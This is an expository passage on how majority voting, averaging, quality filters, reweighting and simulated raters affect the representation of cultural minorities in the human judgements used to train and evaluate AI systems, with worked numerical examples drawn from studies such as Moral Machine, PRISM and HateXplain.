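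The system justification scale shows a much larger effect. *The Mismeasure of Culture* found that alignment reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14. The aligned scores correlated with the raw ones at only 0.44, and Turkey, Serbia and Greece moved from near the bottom to slightly above India. The raw scores correlated better than the aligned ones with social mobility and the quality of government, though not with well-being. This suggests that alignment removed real differences. However, this isn't quite a fair test of alignment, because 52% of the parameters differed between countries, twice the conventional limit. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) also cautions against relying on such correlations.

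In the survey wave where choice was least comparable, Sokolov's model fitted acceptably only after he left out Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In several Muslim-majority countries, acceptance of homosexuality had little to do with acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this mainly to religion rather than to the survey, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. Leaving these countries out makes the remaining scores more comparable but discards a real difference in moral views.

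## What do majority voting and averaging do to a cultural minority?

A majority vote or a mean can discard a moral view even when everyone who holds it took part, and the loss is less obvious than when a comparison leaves out four countries. Minority retention is how far a group's distinct judgements still affect or appear in the result after aggregation or correction.

### Measures of minority retention

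Suppose 80 raters from a larger group and 20 from a smaller one judge 100 posts. Each group is unanimous on every post, but the two groups disagree on 30 of them. We can measure how many of those disputes the smaller group wins, how often the verdict contradicts each group (that group's error rate), and how much of the spread of opinion remains in the output.

| Procedure | Disputes the smaller group wins | Error rate, larger group | Error rate, smaller group | Spread of opinion kept |
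|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 of 30 | 0% | 30% | None |
| Majority vote, published with the percentages | 0 of 30 | 0% | 30% | All |
| Majority vote, but the smaller group decides 10 disputed posts about its own religion | 10 of 30 | 10% | 20% | None |

Publishing the percentages records every dissenting opinion but doesn't change any decisions. Ten decisions change when the smaller group decides some of the posts, though the results then don't show that anyone disagreed.

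The share of disputes a group wins can also rank groups differently from the error rate, which is the share of all posts on which the verdict contradicts the group. A group that disputes 10 posts out of 100 and loses every time has an error rate of 10%. A group that disputes 60 and wins 20 has won a third of its disputes, but its error rate is 40%.

For ratings on a scale, the equivalent of the error rate is the average distance between the output and people's own ratings. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (*When the Majority is Wrong*, 2023) trained language models to predict how offensive raters would find a text, from 0 to 4. A model given only the text was off by 0.49 points when predicting the average rating and by 0.88 when predicting individual ratings. A developer who checked only the first figure would overestimate how closely the model matched people's own ratings.

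Researchers often measure spread with the standard deviation or the entropy of the answers. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when equal numbers choose each option.

### What a vote or a mean discards

In the earlier example of 100 raters from three countries, 41% called an act unacceptable. Majority voting labels that act acceptable, the same label it gives an act that nobody minds. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that because majority voting always discards the less popular ratings, rather than a random selection, it moves the estimated average away from the population's.

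Averaging keeps the 41%, which would be 37% without country C's ten raters. But if the developer then applies a 50% threshold, the act passes with or without them.

Majority voting is still common in datasets of toxic comments, according to *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026). In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that majority voting silences minority perspectives in subjective tasks. Their review is thematic, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

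Small panels make the problem worse. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein were concerned with posts that target a group that makes up only a small part of the rater pool. If the group supplies 10% of raters and each post goes to five raters at random, 59% of posts reach no member of the group, and its members form a majority of the raters on fewer than 1%.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent the raters who produced them by calculating each rater's chance-corrected agreement with the majority label in eight tasks. For "joy", the majority label represented most raters about equally well. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3, and about a third of the 1,481 raters who judged whether texts were positive or negative had similarly low agreement.

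Some of those raters may have been careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups in the data on positive and negative texts. White raters' agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 and Black raters' 0.37 (p = 0.03), while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is only about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group. The p-value may be too low, because the test used about 2,390 observations from a dataset with 1,481 raters, so it may have counted some people more than once. Rating whether a text is positive also isn't a value judgement, so this is only indirect evidence about judgements of right and wrong.

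### Averaging the preferences of 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Noothigattu and colleagues, combines people's underlying preferences instead of their verdicts on each item, using 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

The model represents each possible outcome of a crash by 23 features, such as how many girls or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each visitor has an estimated preference vector, a list of 23 weights, one per feature. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If a visitor's weights are −3 for each girl killed and −1 for each dog, an outcome that kills one girl and two dogs scores −5. The model assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher score, and are more likely to do so when the difference is large.

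The researchers then took the unweighted mean of all 1.3 million vectors. A car would use this average vector to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers wanted a single vector because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide, too little time to evaluate millions of individual models.

The researchers tested the average by comparing its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the results of a vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. The vote used the Borda count, which awards points by rank. With only two options, this is the same as a majority vote, so the 98.2% measures how often the average agreed with the majority. The average differed from the majority in at most 1.8% of two-outcome dilemmas, and some of those were probably near-ties in which the sampled votes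 came out the wrong way.

The individual vectors are also rough, because visitors made about 14 choices each, too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel out in the average. But views that few people hold also have little effect on an average, whether or not they are mistakes. The researchers suggest summarising voters with several models instead of one, but leave open how to combine those models into a decision.

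### How far a minority can move the average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this averaging does to a minority. Their model divides a population into two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector, of length 1. If the two vectors point the same way, the groups agree on every dilemma. If they are at right angles, the groups agree on half, and if they point in opposite directions, the groups never agree. This assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, so that no kind of trade-off comes up more than any other.

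The average is also an arrow, somewhere between the two, and only its direction affects decisions. The minority wins a dispute when the dilemma falls in the gap between the majority's arrow and the average:

minority's share of disputes = angle between majority and average ÷ angle between majority and minority

Take a minority of 20% whose arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. The average goes 0.8 in the majority's direction and 0.2 in the minority's, which puts it 14.0 degrees from the majority. The minority wins 14.0/90, or 15.6% of disputes. The formula gives these results for a 20% minority at other angles:

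| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All dilemmas decided against the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% | 13% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% | 42% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% | 78% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The minority's influence on the average is always smaller than its 20% share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. When the two groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's arrow points mostly against the majority's, so it mainly shortens the average instead of turning it.

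The 20% minority wins some disputes under averaging, but would win none if a majority vote decided each dilemma. Feffer and colleagues show that taking the median of each weight also gives the majority every dispute, while letting a randomly chosen person's preferences decide would give the minority 20% of disputes, in proportion to its size.

These results assume that people report their preferences honestly. If groups can exaggerate, the majority can cancel out the minority's influence by choosing a report that aligns the average exactly with its own true preferences, whatever the minority reports. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, where each group makes one definite report and neither could do better by changing it, the majority therefore wins every dispute. With a 20% minority, the majority does this by reporting a vector tilted 14.5 degrees away from the minority.

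No such equilibrium exists if the groups are more than about 165 degrees apart with a minority of 20%, or more than about 138 degrees apart with a minority of 40%. Each group would then always have a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't have to coordinate for this to happen, as long as they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably had little reason to exaggerate, because researchers built the site to study how people make ethical decisions. People would have more reason to exaggerate if they knew their answers would set the rules for real cars.

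The assumption that everyone in a group judges alike matters more when applying the numbers to real groups. Country explains only a few per cent of the variation in individual judgements, so the judgements of real cultural groups overlap heavily. Feffer and colleagues say the problems remain when people within a group differ, but they don't calculate how large they would then be.

Disagreement within a group shortens its average arrow and so reduces its influence. A 20% minority whose average arrow has half the normal length would have the same influence as a united group half its size. At 90 degrees from a united majority, it would win 7.9% of disputes, compared with 15.6% if it were united. A divided majority would lose influence in the same way. In the Moral Machine system, people who answer more consistently also get larger weights, and therefore longer arrows, so a group has more influence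 when its members answer consistently.

### When quality control removes dissent

Before combining answers, researchers often try to identify unreliable raters. Many of their methods treat departure from the group as a sign of unreliability.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is one of the most influential methods for combining raters' labels. According to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), it estimates how likely each rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer, without knowing the true answers. An analyst can start by treating the majority labels as true and calculating each rater's error rates. The analyst then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

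In the simplest case, where a rater is equally accurate on hateful and harmless posts, the weight of a vote is ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). Suppose the model estimates that raters from the majority culture are 95% accurate and those from the minority culture 70%, because the two cultures often disagree. Their votes then weigh 2.94 and 0.85. If three minority raters call a post hateful and two majority raters call it harmless, an unweighted vote labels it hateful, but the weighted vote labels it harmless by 5.89 to 2.54, even though the minority has more raters. If the minority's estimated accuracy fell below 50%, its votes would have negative weights, and calling a post hateful would count as evidence that it was harmless.

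The full model estimates separate error rates for hateful and harmless posts, so it can detect that a group is stricter than others. But it still treats the strictness as an error and corrects for it. This correction makes sense if the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture. For value judgements, the correction assumes the objectivist view that there is one right answer, and also that the larger group is usually closer to it.

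Consensus-based assessment scores each person by how far their ratings are from the group's mean ratings, or by how strongly the two correlate. It assumes that novices make different mistakes, so the average of many novices' ratings resembles the judgement of experts. In some fields, the averages of large groups do correlate strongly with experts' ratings. But if 80 people rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 20 people from another culture rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the means are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4. Everyone in the larger group then gets a correlation of 1, and everyone in the smaller group gets −1, the lowest possible score, even though its members agree with each other completely.

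A harsher approach is to remove low-scoring raters. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters remove spammers or dissenters. They used two datasets in which researchers had already identified the spammers: 19 of 123 raters in DICES-350, which collects judgements about AI safety, and 40 of 207 workers in a survey about working on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One filter removed raters who, on average, agreed little with the others. A second, CrowdTruth, also scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items. A third, MACE, estimates how likely each rater is to give the true answer instead of spamming.

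In the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter classified workers more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. In DICES-350, MACE and the simple agreement filter beat that baseline, and did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because beyond that, all the filters moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the spread of opinion fastest.

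The filters failed partly because they are designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most of the spammers in these datasets answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who clicks "no" on everything agrees with the majority whenever most people say no, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter.

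The study used only two datasets, and their spam labels may contain mistakes. It also measured the loss of dissent, not of particular cultures, and a filter could remove dissenters from every culture at the same rate.

In some studies, people who failed attention checks, which test whether people are reading the questions, differed from those who passed. The survey *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) found that failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. Those who failed tended to be younger, male and less educated. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* reports that Black students were more likely than others to fail at least one check, while age and gender made no significant difference.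 In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, the 33 people who failed the checks scored differently on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety and self-control, from the 919 who passed every criterion.

Attention checks don't depend on a person's opinions, so they are less likely than agreement filters to remove dissenters. They can still change the make-up of a panel. A project that recruits equal numbers in India and Britain and then drops everyone who fails may end up with a mostly British panel if the Indian recruits fail more often.

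Researchers also drop groups that are too small to analyse. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities in this way. Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison of racial groups left out every group with fewer than 50 raters, including the Middle Eastern group, which had two. They could have learned very little from an average of two people's ratings, but such exclusions mean that the smallest groups are missing from research on whether small groups' views are lost in majority votes.

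Quality control can affect answers before anyone analyses them. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in the Global South who hide their own views and guess what the client wants, because they fear losing their pay. If that is common, high agreement between cultures may partly reflect how the client pays.

### Disagreement in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

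The researchers attribute this to different thresholds for hate. Raters also highlighted the words that justified their label. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, which makes it less likely that they were misreading the posts.

The evidence that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary is weaker than it looks. With three pairs of labels, an even spread would put about a third of two-way disagreements there. The significance test the paper cites compares how often raters disagreed about hateful, offensive and normal posts, not which two labels they were split between. Offensive posts had the most disagreement (68%), but "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can depart from it in either direction.

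Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts where raters were unanimous and 58% of those where they disagreed. On the disputed posts, about 30% of its predictions matched a dissenting rater. That is close to a lone dissenter's one-third share of the votes, but some of those matches are probably just the model's mistakes.

None of this shows that a cultural minority was outvoted. HateXplain has no demographic data on its raters, and with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could reflect culture, personal taste or a mistake. A culturally uniform population could produce the same amount of disagreement. If 80% of people would choose the same label for each post and 10% would choose each of the other two, three random raters would disagree on 48.6% of posts.

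### The case for majority rule

Majority voting is good at removing noise. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein criticise majority labels for offensive text, but they accept that combining judgements works well when the true answer is clear, because the few raters who disagree were probably not paying attention.

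Some decisions also need a single verdict. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and a car must either swerve or stay on course. When raters disagree, any verdict contradicts some of them, and a majority vote contradicts the fewest. In the example with 80 and 20 raters, siding with the smaller group would contradict four times as many people as it satisfied.

That argument is strongest when different people are in the minority each time, because everyone then wins more often than they lose. Many disputes are probably like this, since most variation in judgements lies between individuals within a country. The argument is weaker when the same group keeps losing, as could happen to Indian raters on a mostly American panel judging the chatbot replies in DICES-990.

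Majority rule is also transparent, because anyone with the individual answers can recount them. Checking a Dawid–Skene verdict means rerunning a statistical model and accepting its assumptions. But a recount can't show whether the right people were on the panel. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, changing who was on the panel changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

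## Can recruitment, weighting or simulated raters correct the balance?

A developer whose raters come mostly from one country can recruit people elsewhere, give more weight to the few raters from other countries, or use a language model to simulate the missing raters. Recruitment and weighting can correct an imbalance between groups that the developer can reach and identify, although weighting makes the overall judgement less precise. Language models have so far been poor substitutes for raters, because they understate the differences between societies and often misjudge which societies are stricter.

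### Who answers on the main platforms

Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific let registered workers choose from a list of tasks. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 75% of MTurk workers were in the United States and 16% in India. MTurk's American workers also differ from other Americans. In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, 8% of MTurk respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 33% on a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. MTurk users are also more likely than other Americans to lean Democratic, according to *Trust over repeated interactions*. Graduates are also overrepresented on Prolific. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports that 57.7% of its active British and American members had degrees in April 2023, compared with about 40% of working-age adults in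 the two countries.

The make-up of a platform can change quickly. In July 2021, a blogger recommended Prolific to her audience of mostly young women as a way to make money, which distorted the platform's demographics (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*).

Some AI projects hire raters through vendors, whose pools can look very different. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor recruited 56% of the annotators in India, 24% in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. More than half of its technical pool had engineering degrees. A developer who used such a pool for value judgements would avoid an American majority but learn little about the values of Indians who never went to university.

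Survey-panel companies such as Lucid invite people who have already signed up for surveys, so they can fill quotas (target numbers for each group). *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine online sources with 13,053 participants. The samples that relied on quotas matched the population more closely, even on attitudes that the quotas didn't cover. But their participants answered less carefully, largely because more of them used mobile phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

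### Recruiting to a quota

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how far quotas can correct the balance of a crowd of raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, who talked to 21 language models and rated their replies. Prolific could supply samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only for Britain and the United States. For the rest of the world, the researchers set up 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each region similar numbers of participants. Quotas can only select from people who have joined the platform, and although the participants were born in 75 countries, they all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

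Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one language model for everybody. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people from the American sample, found the model that those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and groups of men tended to pick worse models for everyone else. Yet groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population better on average than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample, while leaving non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw.

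PRISM's ratings are only partly value judgements. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the reasons that PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. About 11% mentioned agreement with their values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Balancing the panel therefore does more to balance opinions about what makes a reply useful than opinions about right and wrong.

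A larger dataset, Community Alignment, also reaches people who don't speak English. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to compare chatbot replies, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so readers can see how people disagree about the same item, whereas in PRISM each person rated only their own conversations. But only 2,215 of the participants belong to the subsets that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues don't call even these subsets representative, because they didn't match them to the population by education or region.

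Good recruitment achieves little if none of the options expresses a rater's view. Someone who is grieving might want a reply that affirms their faith, but if every option is secular, they have to choose a secular one, and the dataset records a secular preference. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within each country in the values that people preferred in replies. The 21 language models they tested mostly gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression, at least in English. When a model generated four replies independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values at once raised this to 60%.

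Balancing culture and demographics together also takes many raters. Four cultural quadrants, two genders and three age groups make 24 combinations, so putting ten raters in each requires 240 ratings per item. This may be why none of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined set quotas for both cultural background and the standard demographics.

### Weighting the raters who took part

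Post-stratification is cheaper than recruiting again. The analyst sorts raters into groups after they have answered and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the raters

Suppose in the earlier example of 100 raters, the populations of A, B and C are in the ratio 20 to 50 to 30.

| Country | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight of each rater | "Unacceptable" |
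|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 30% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3 | 80% |

The weighted share is 0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 60%. The act passes at the unweighted share of 41% but fails at the weighted share.

The new figure is less precise, because the 30 raters from B and C supply 80% of the weight. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size:

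effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 100² ÷ 221, or about 45, so the 100 raters provide roughly as much information as 45 people drawn at random from the three populations combined. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for a random sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be below 50%. Recruiting 20, 50 and 30 people from the three populations would have avoided this loss of precision.

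Before calculating any weights, the developer has to decide whose views should count.

| Who counts | Weight of A : B : C | "Unacceptable" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever took part | 70 : 20 : 10 | 41% | Passes |
| Every person equally | 20 : 50 : 30 | 60% | Fails |
| Every country equally | 1 : 1 : 1 | 57% | Fails |
| People affected by the act, if 80% live in A and 10% each in B and C | 80 : 10 : 10 | 38% | Passes |

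Giving each person equal weight and giving each country equal weight happen to lead to the same conclusion here, but they wouldn't if the countries' populations were in the same ratio as their numbers of raters.

The result also depends on which characteristics define the groups. Ten of B's 20 raters came from one religious community and ten from another, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second called the act unacceptable. If 90% of B's population belongs to the second, more tolerant community, B's true share is nearer 36% than 60%. Weighting by religion as well as country lowers the overall figure from 60% to 48%, and the act passes again. But the developer can make this correction only if the raters reported their religion and B's census recorded it. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a guide to such adjustments, cites evidence that the choice of characteristics matters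 more than the choice of statistical model.

Weights can't supply views that nobody in the sample holds. If a group has no raters, the formula divides by zero, so the analyst notices the gap. Gaps within a group are harder to spot. Suppose all ten of C's raters have internet access, but half of C's population doesn't, and only 40% of that half would call the act unacceptable. The true share in C is then 60%, not the 80% found among its raters. Weighting by country alone triples the influence of those ten raters and gives 60% for all three countries combined, when the true share is 54%.

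### Borrowing information for small groups

Sorting raters by country, religion, age and education soon leaves groups with one or two people in them. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), a method popular in political science, estimates the views of such groups partly from the answers of others. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, explain the steps. Researchers record each rater's characteristics and find out how many people in the population have each combination of them. They then fit a multilevel model that predicts answers from these characteristics, use it to estimate the average answer for every combination, and combine the estimates:

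population estimate = Σ (people in the group × estimate for the group) ÷ total population

The model moves each group's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the group has few raters. Suppose we use a simple version in which the true shares in A, B and C are scattered around 57% with a standard deviation of 15 points. C's estimate then falls from 80% to about 69%, because it rests on only ten raters. A's estimate rests on 70 raters and rises only from 30% to about 33%. The combined estimate for the three populations falls from 60% to about 57%.

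This adjustment, known as partial pooling, prevents a few odd answers from deciding the result. But if people in C really are stricter, it understates how much they differ, and the understatement is greatest for the groups with the fewest raters. An analyst who wants to preserve minority views should therefore report the unpooled answers too.

Kennedy and Gelman doubt that MRP would be much use with a sample of about 50 people. They also stress that it can't recover differences that the sample doesn't contain, so a model fitted to students can't show how the elderly would answer. Like simple weighting, MRP relies on the assumption that people who didn't take part would answer like participants with the same recorded characteristics. Pollsters can test that assumption against election results, but researchers have no equivalent check on an estimate of how many Indians would call a meme hateful.

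### Tests on ratings of offensive language

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether weighting raters improves software trained on their answers. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies the answers of underrepresented raters until each group's share matches its share of the target population. Copying an answer once has the same effect as giving it a weight of 2.

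The researchers started with 3,000 tweets judged by real people, and simulated a population in which half were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half were less likely. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points in each direction. A representative dataset had six answers per tweet from each half. They then deleted three of the six answers from the more sensitive half, and in a corrected version they copied the three that remained.

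For offensive language, models trained on the corrected data predicted the share of people who would object about as well as models trained on the representative data. Models trained on the unbalanced data did worse, and their errors grew as the two halves moved further apart. Yet their yes-or-no labels were about as accurate as the others', partly because deleting three sensitive raters lowers the expected share of "offensive" answers by only a third of the shift, or at most 10 points. The majority label is likely to change only for tweets already close to 50%.

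The correction brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. It worked better among tweets that 40% to 60% of people had objected to.

These results are probably close to the best case, because the researchers knew which half every simulated rater belonged to and the shift was the same for everyone in that half. Country and religion predict a real person's judgements much less reliably. Copying also adds no new opinions, so each tweet in the corrected data has twelve answers from nine raters but an effective sample size of eight.

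In the comparison of nine online samples, weights could recover the average effect of an experimental treatment in the population, but not how that effect differed between groups. Researchers may therefore be unable to rely on weights to tell whether a change of wording affects Indians and Americans differently.

### Using another culture, or part of one

Yao and colleagues tested whether a more convenient group could stand in for a whole culture. For their dataset, Re3Culture, they recruited at least 150 people from each of four cultures (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). They screened participants for lasting ties to the culture and sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. They treated each full sample as the reference and measured how much other groups' answers to a values questionnaire differed from that sample's answers.

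Small random subsets of the target culture's sample were closer to the reference than samples from other cultures were. Random subsets were also closer than subsets limited to a single demographic group. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Part of that 0.306 may be noise, because demographic groups are smaller than full samples. Still, the comparison with random subsets suggests that a panel of only young South Koreans can misrepresent South Korea.

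Choosing raters by their general values may not make their particular judgements much more representative of a culture. Yao and colleagues used questionnaire answers to predict which of two values participants would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same participants also described their personal values and the values they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues warn that beliefs about a community may repeat stereotypes, overlook less visible groups and lag behind changes in what people privately think. But someone who asks a chatbot how to behave at a Japanese funeral needs to know what the other mourners expect. Users' own judgements are a better guide to whether they will find a reply offensive. A project that asks raters to judge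 for their whole country, as *Pluralis v0.1* does, may therefore get different answers from one that asks for their own views, even with a perfectly balanced panel.

### Language models as stand-in raters

Language models can estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants, according to earlier research that Eriksson and colleagues cite. They are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average ratings in their 90-society survey. The predicted differences between societies were only 43–49% as large as the measured ones. Each model's predictions were also only weakly correlated with the actual ratings across societies, with average correlations over the 150 scenarios of 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and the models'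 answers raised this range only to 0.26–0.40.

Multiplying each model's two figures gives a rough idea of the combined effect. If people in one society rate a behaviour one point less acceptable than the average society does, the models' estimate for that society would typically be only 0.10 to 0.16 points below average. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on both measures.

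The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped a little, raising the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 on a subset of societies and scenarios. But none of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were close to their own estimates for the United States and other English-speaking countries.

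Some studies report higher correlations. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's moral scores correlated at 0.44 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 with a Pew Research Center survey. These correlations pool countries and topics, so they partly reflect how well the model's scores match what people everywhere accept or condemn.

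Simulated raters may be least accurate for the people a developer most needs to add. In Yao and colleagues' tests, simulated participants with different demographic profiles gave less varied answers than real people did. In nearly all the cultures, their answers were closer to what real participants thought their community expected than to those participants' own values. They also tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

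Telling a model which culture to represent doesn't necessarily correct the balance. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese raters answered evaluative questions about 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. Six language models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so on disputed images they tended to match the more lenient group, which was usually the Chinese raters. Even when prompted to answer as Americans, five of the six rated Chinese images closer to the Chinese average than to the American one. Showing the models examples of human ratings made this worse. The researchers chose images that divided the two groups, so models may not favour Chinese views in general. More likely, a model that avoids low scores will favour whichever culture is more lenient about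 the items being rated.

Saakyan and colleagues trained two models and prompted two others to predict whether a majority in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three test datasets with raters from all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that calls everything unsafe. All four models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better, but the result doesn't support replacing human raters.

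Models were more useful for deciding which items people should review. Saakyan and colleagues trained them to distinguish culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from comments every quadrant considered safe, using equal numbers of each. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of sensitive comments it caught with the share of its warnings that were right. Flagging every comment would have scored about 0.67, so the improvement is small.

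The model could still save some work. Suppose it catches 72% of sensitive comments and wrongly flags 28% of the others, which would produce an F1 of 0.72 in a balanced test. About 11% of the comments in D3CODE as a whole are sensitive. If the model worked equally well there, it would flag about a third of all comments, and raters from all the quadrants could review those and see 72% of the sensitive ones. A random sample of the same size would include about 33% of them. In practice the model would probably do somewhat worse, because the test left out comments that every quadrant considers unsafe, and it might flag many of those too.

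## Can a statistical model keep several cultural standards apart?

Some statistical models estimate a separate set of answers for each group of raters, sometimes without any information about who belongs to which group. Recruitment and weighting, by contrast, only change how much each culture contributes to a single verdict. The separate estimates are fairly reliable when enough members of each group have judged the same items, but less so for small groups. A platform that needs a single decision still has to choose between the groups' answers.

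### Working out the answers from agreement

An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious gets conflicting answers and has no answer key. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them. Their approach, cultural consensus theory, relies on the fact that people who know a subject well often agree with each other, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

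Each rater has a competence, D, which is the probability that the rater knows the shared answer to an item. The theory assumes that raters answer independently, that they guess when they don't know, and that all items are equally hard. If two raters both know the answer to a true-or-false item, they agree. If at least one of them is guessing, they agree half the time. For raters i and j, this gives

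share of items on which they agree = Dᵢ × Dⱼ + (1 − Dᵢ × Dⱼ) ÷ 2

which rearranges to

Dᵢ × Dⱼ = 2 × share − 1

Solving for competence takes at least three raters, because a single pair gives only one equation for two unknowns. Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose Kofi and Lena agree on 86% of items, Kofi and Mai on 72.5%, and Lena and Mai on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Kofi's competence, 0.81, so his competence is 0.9. Lena's is then 0.8 and Mai's 0.5. With more raters, the equations rarely fit exactly, and the analyst uses factor analysis to find the competences that fit best.

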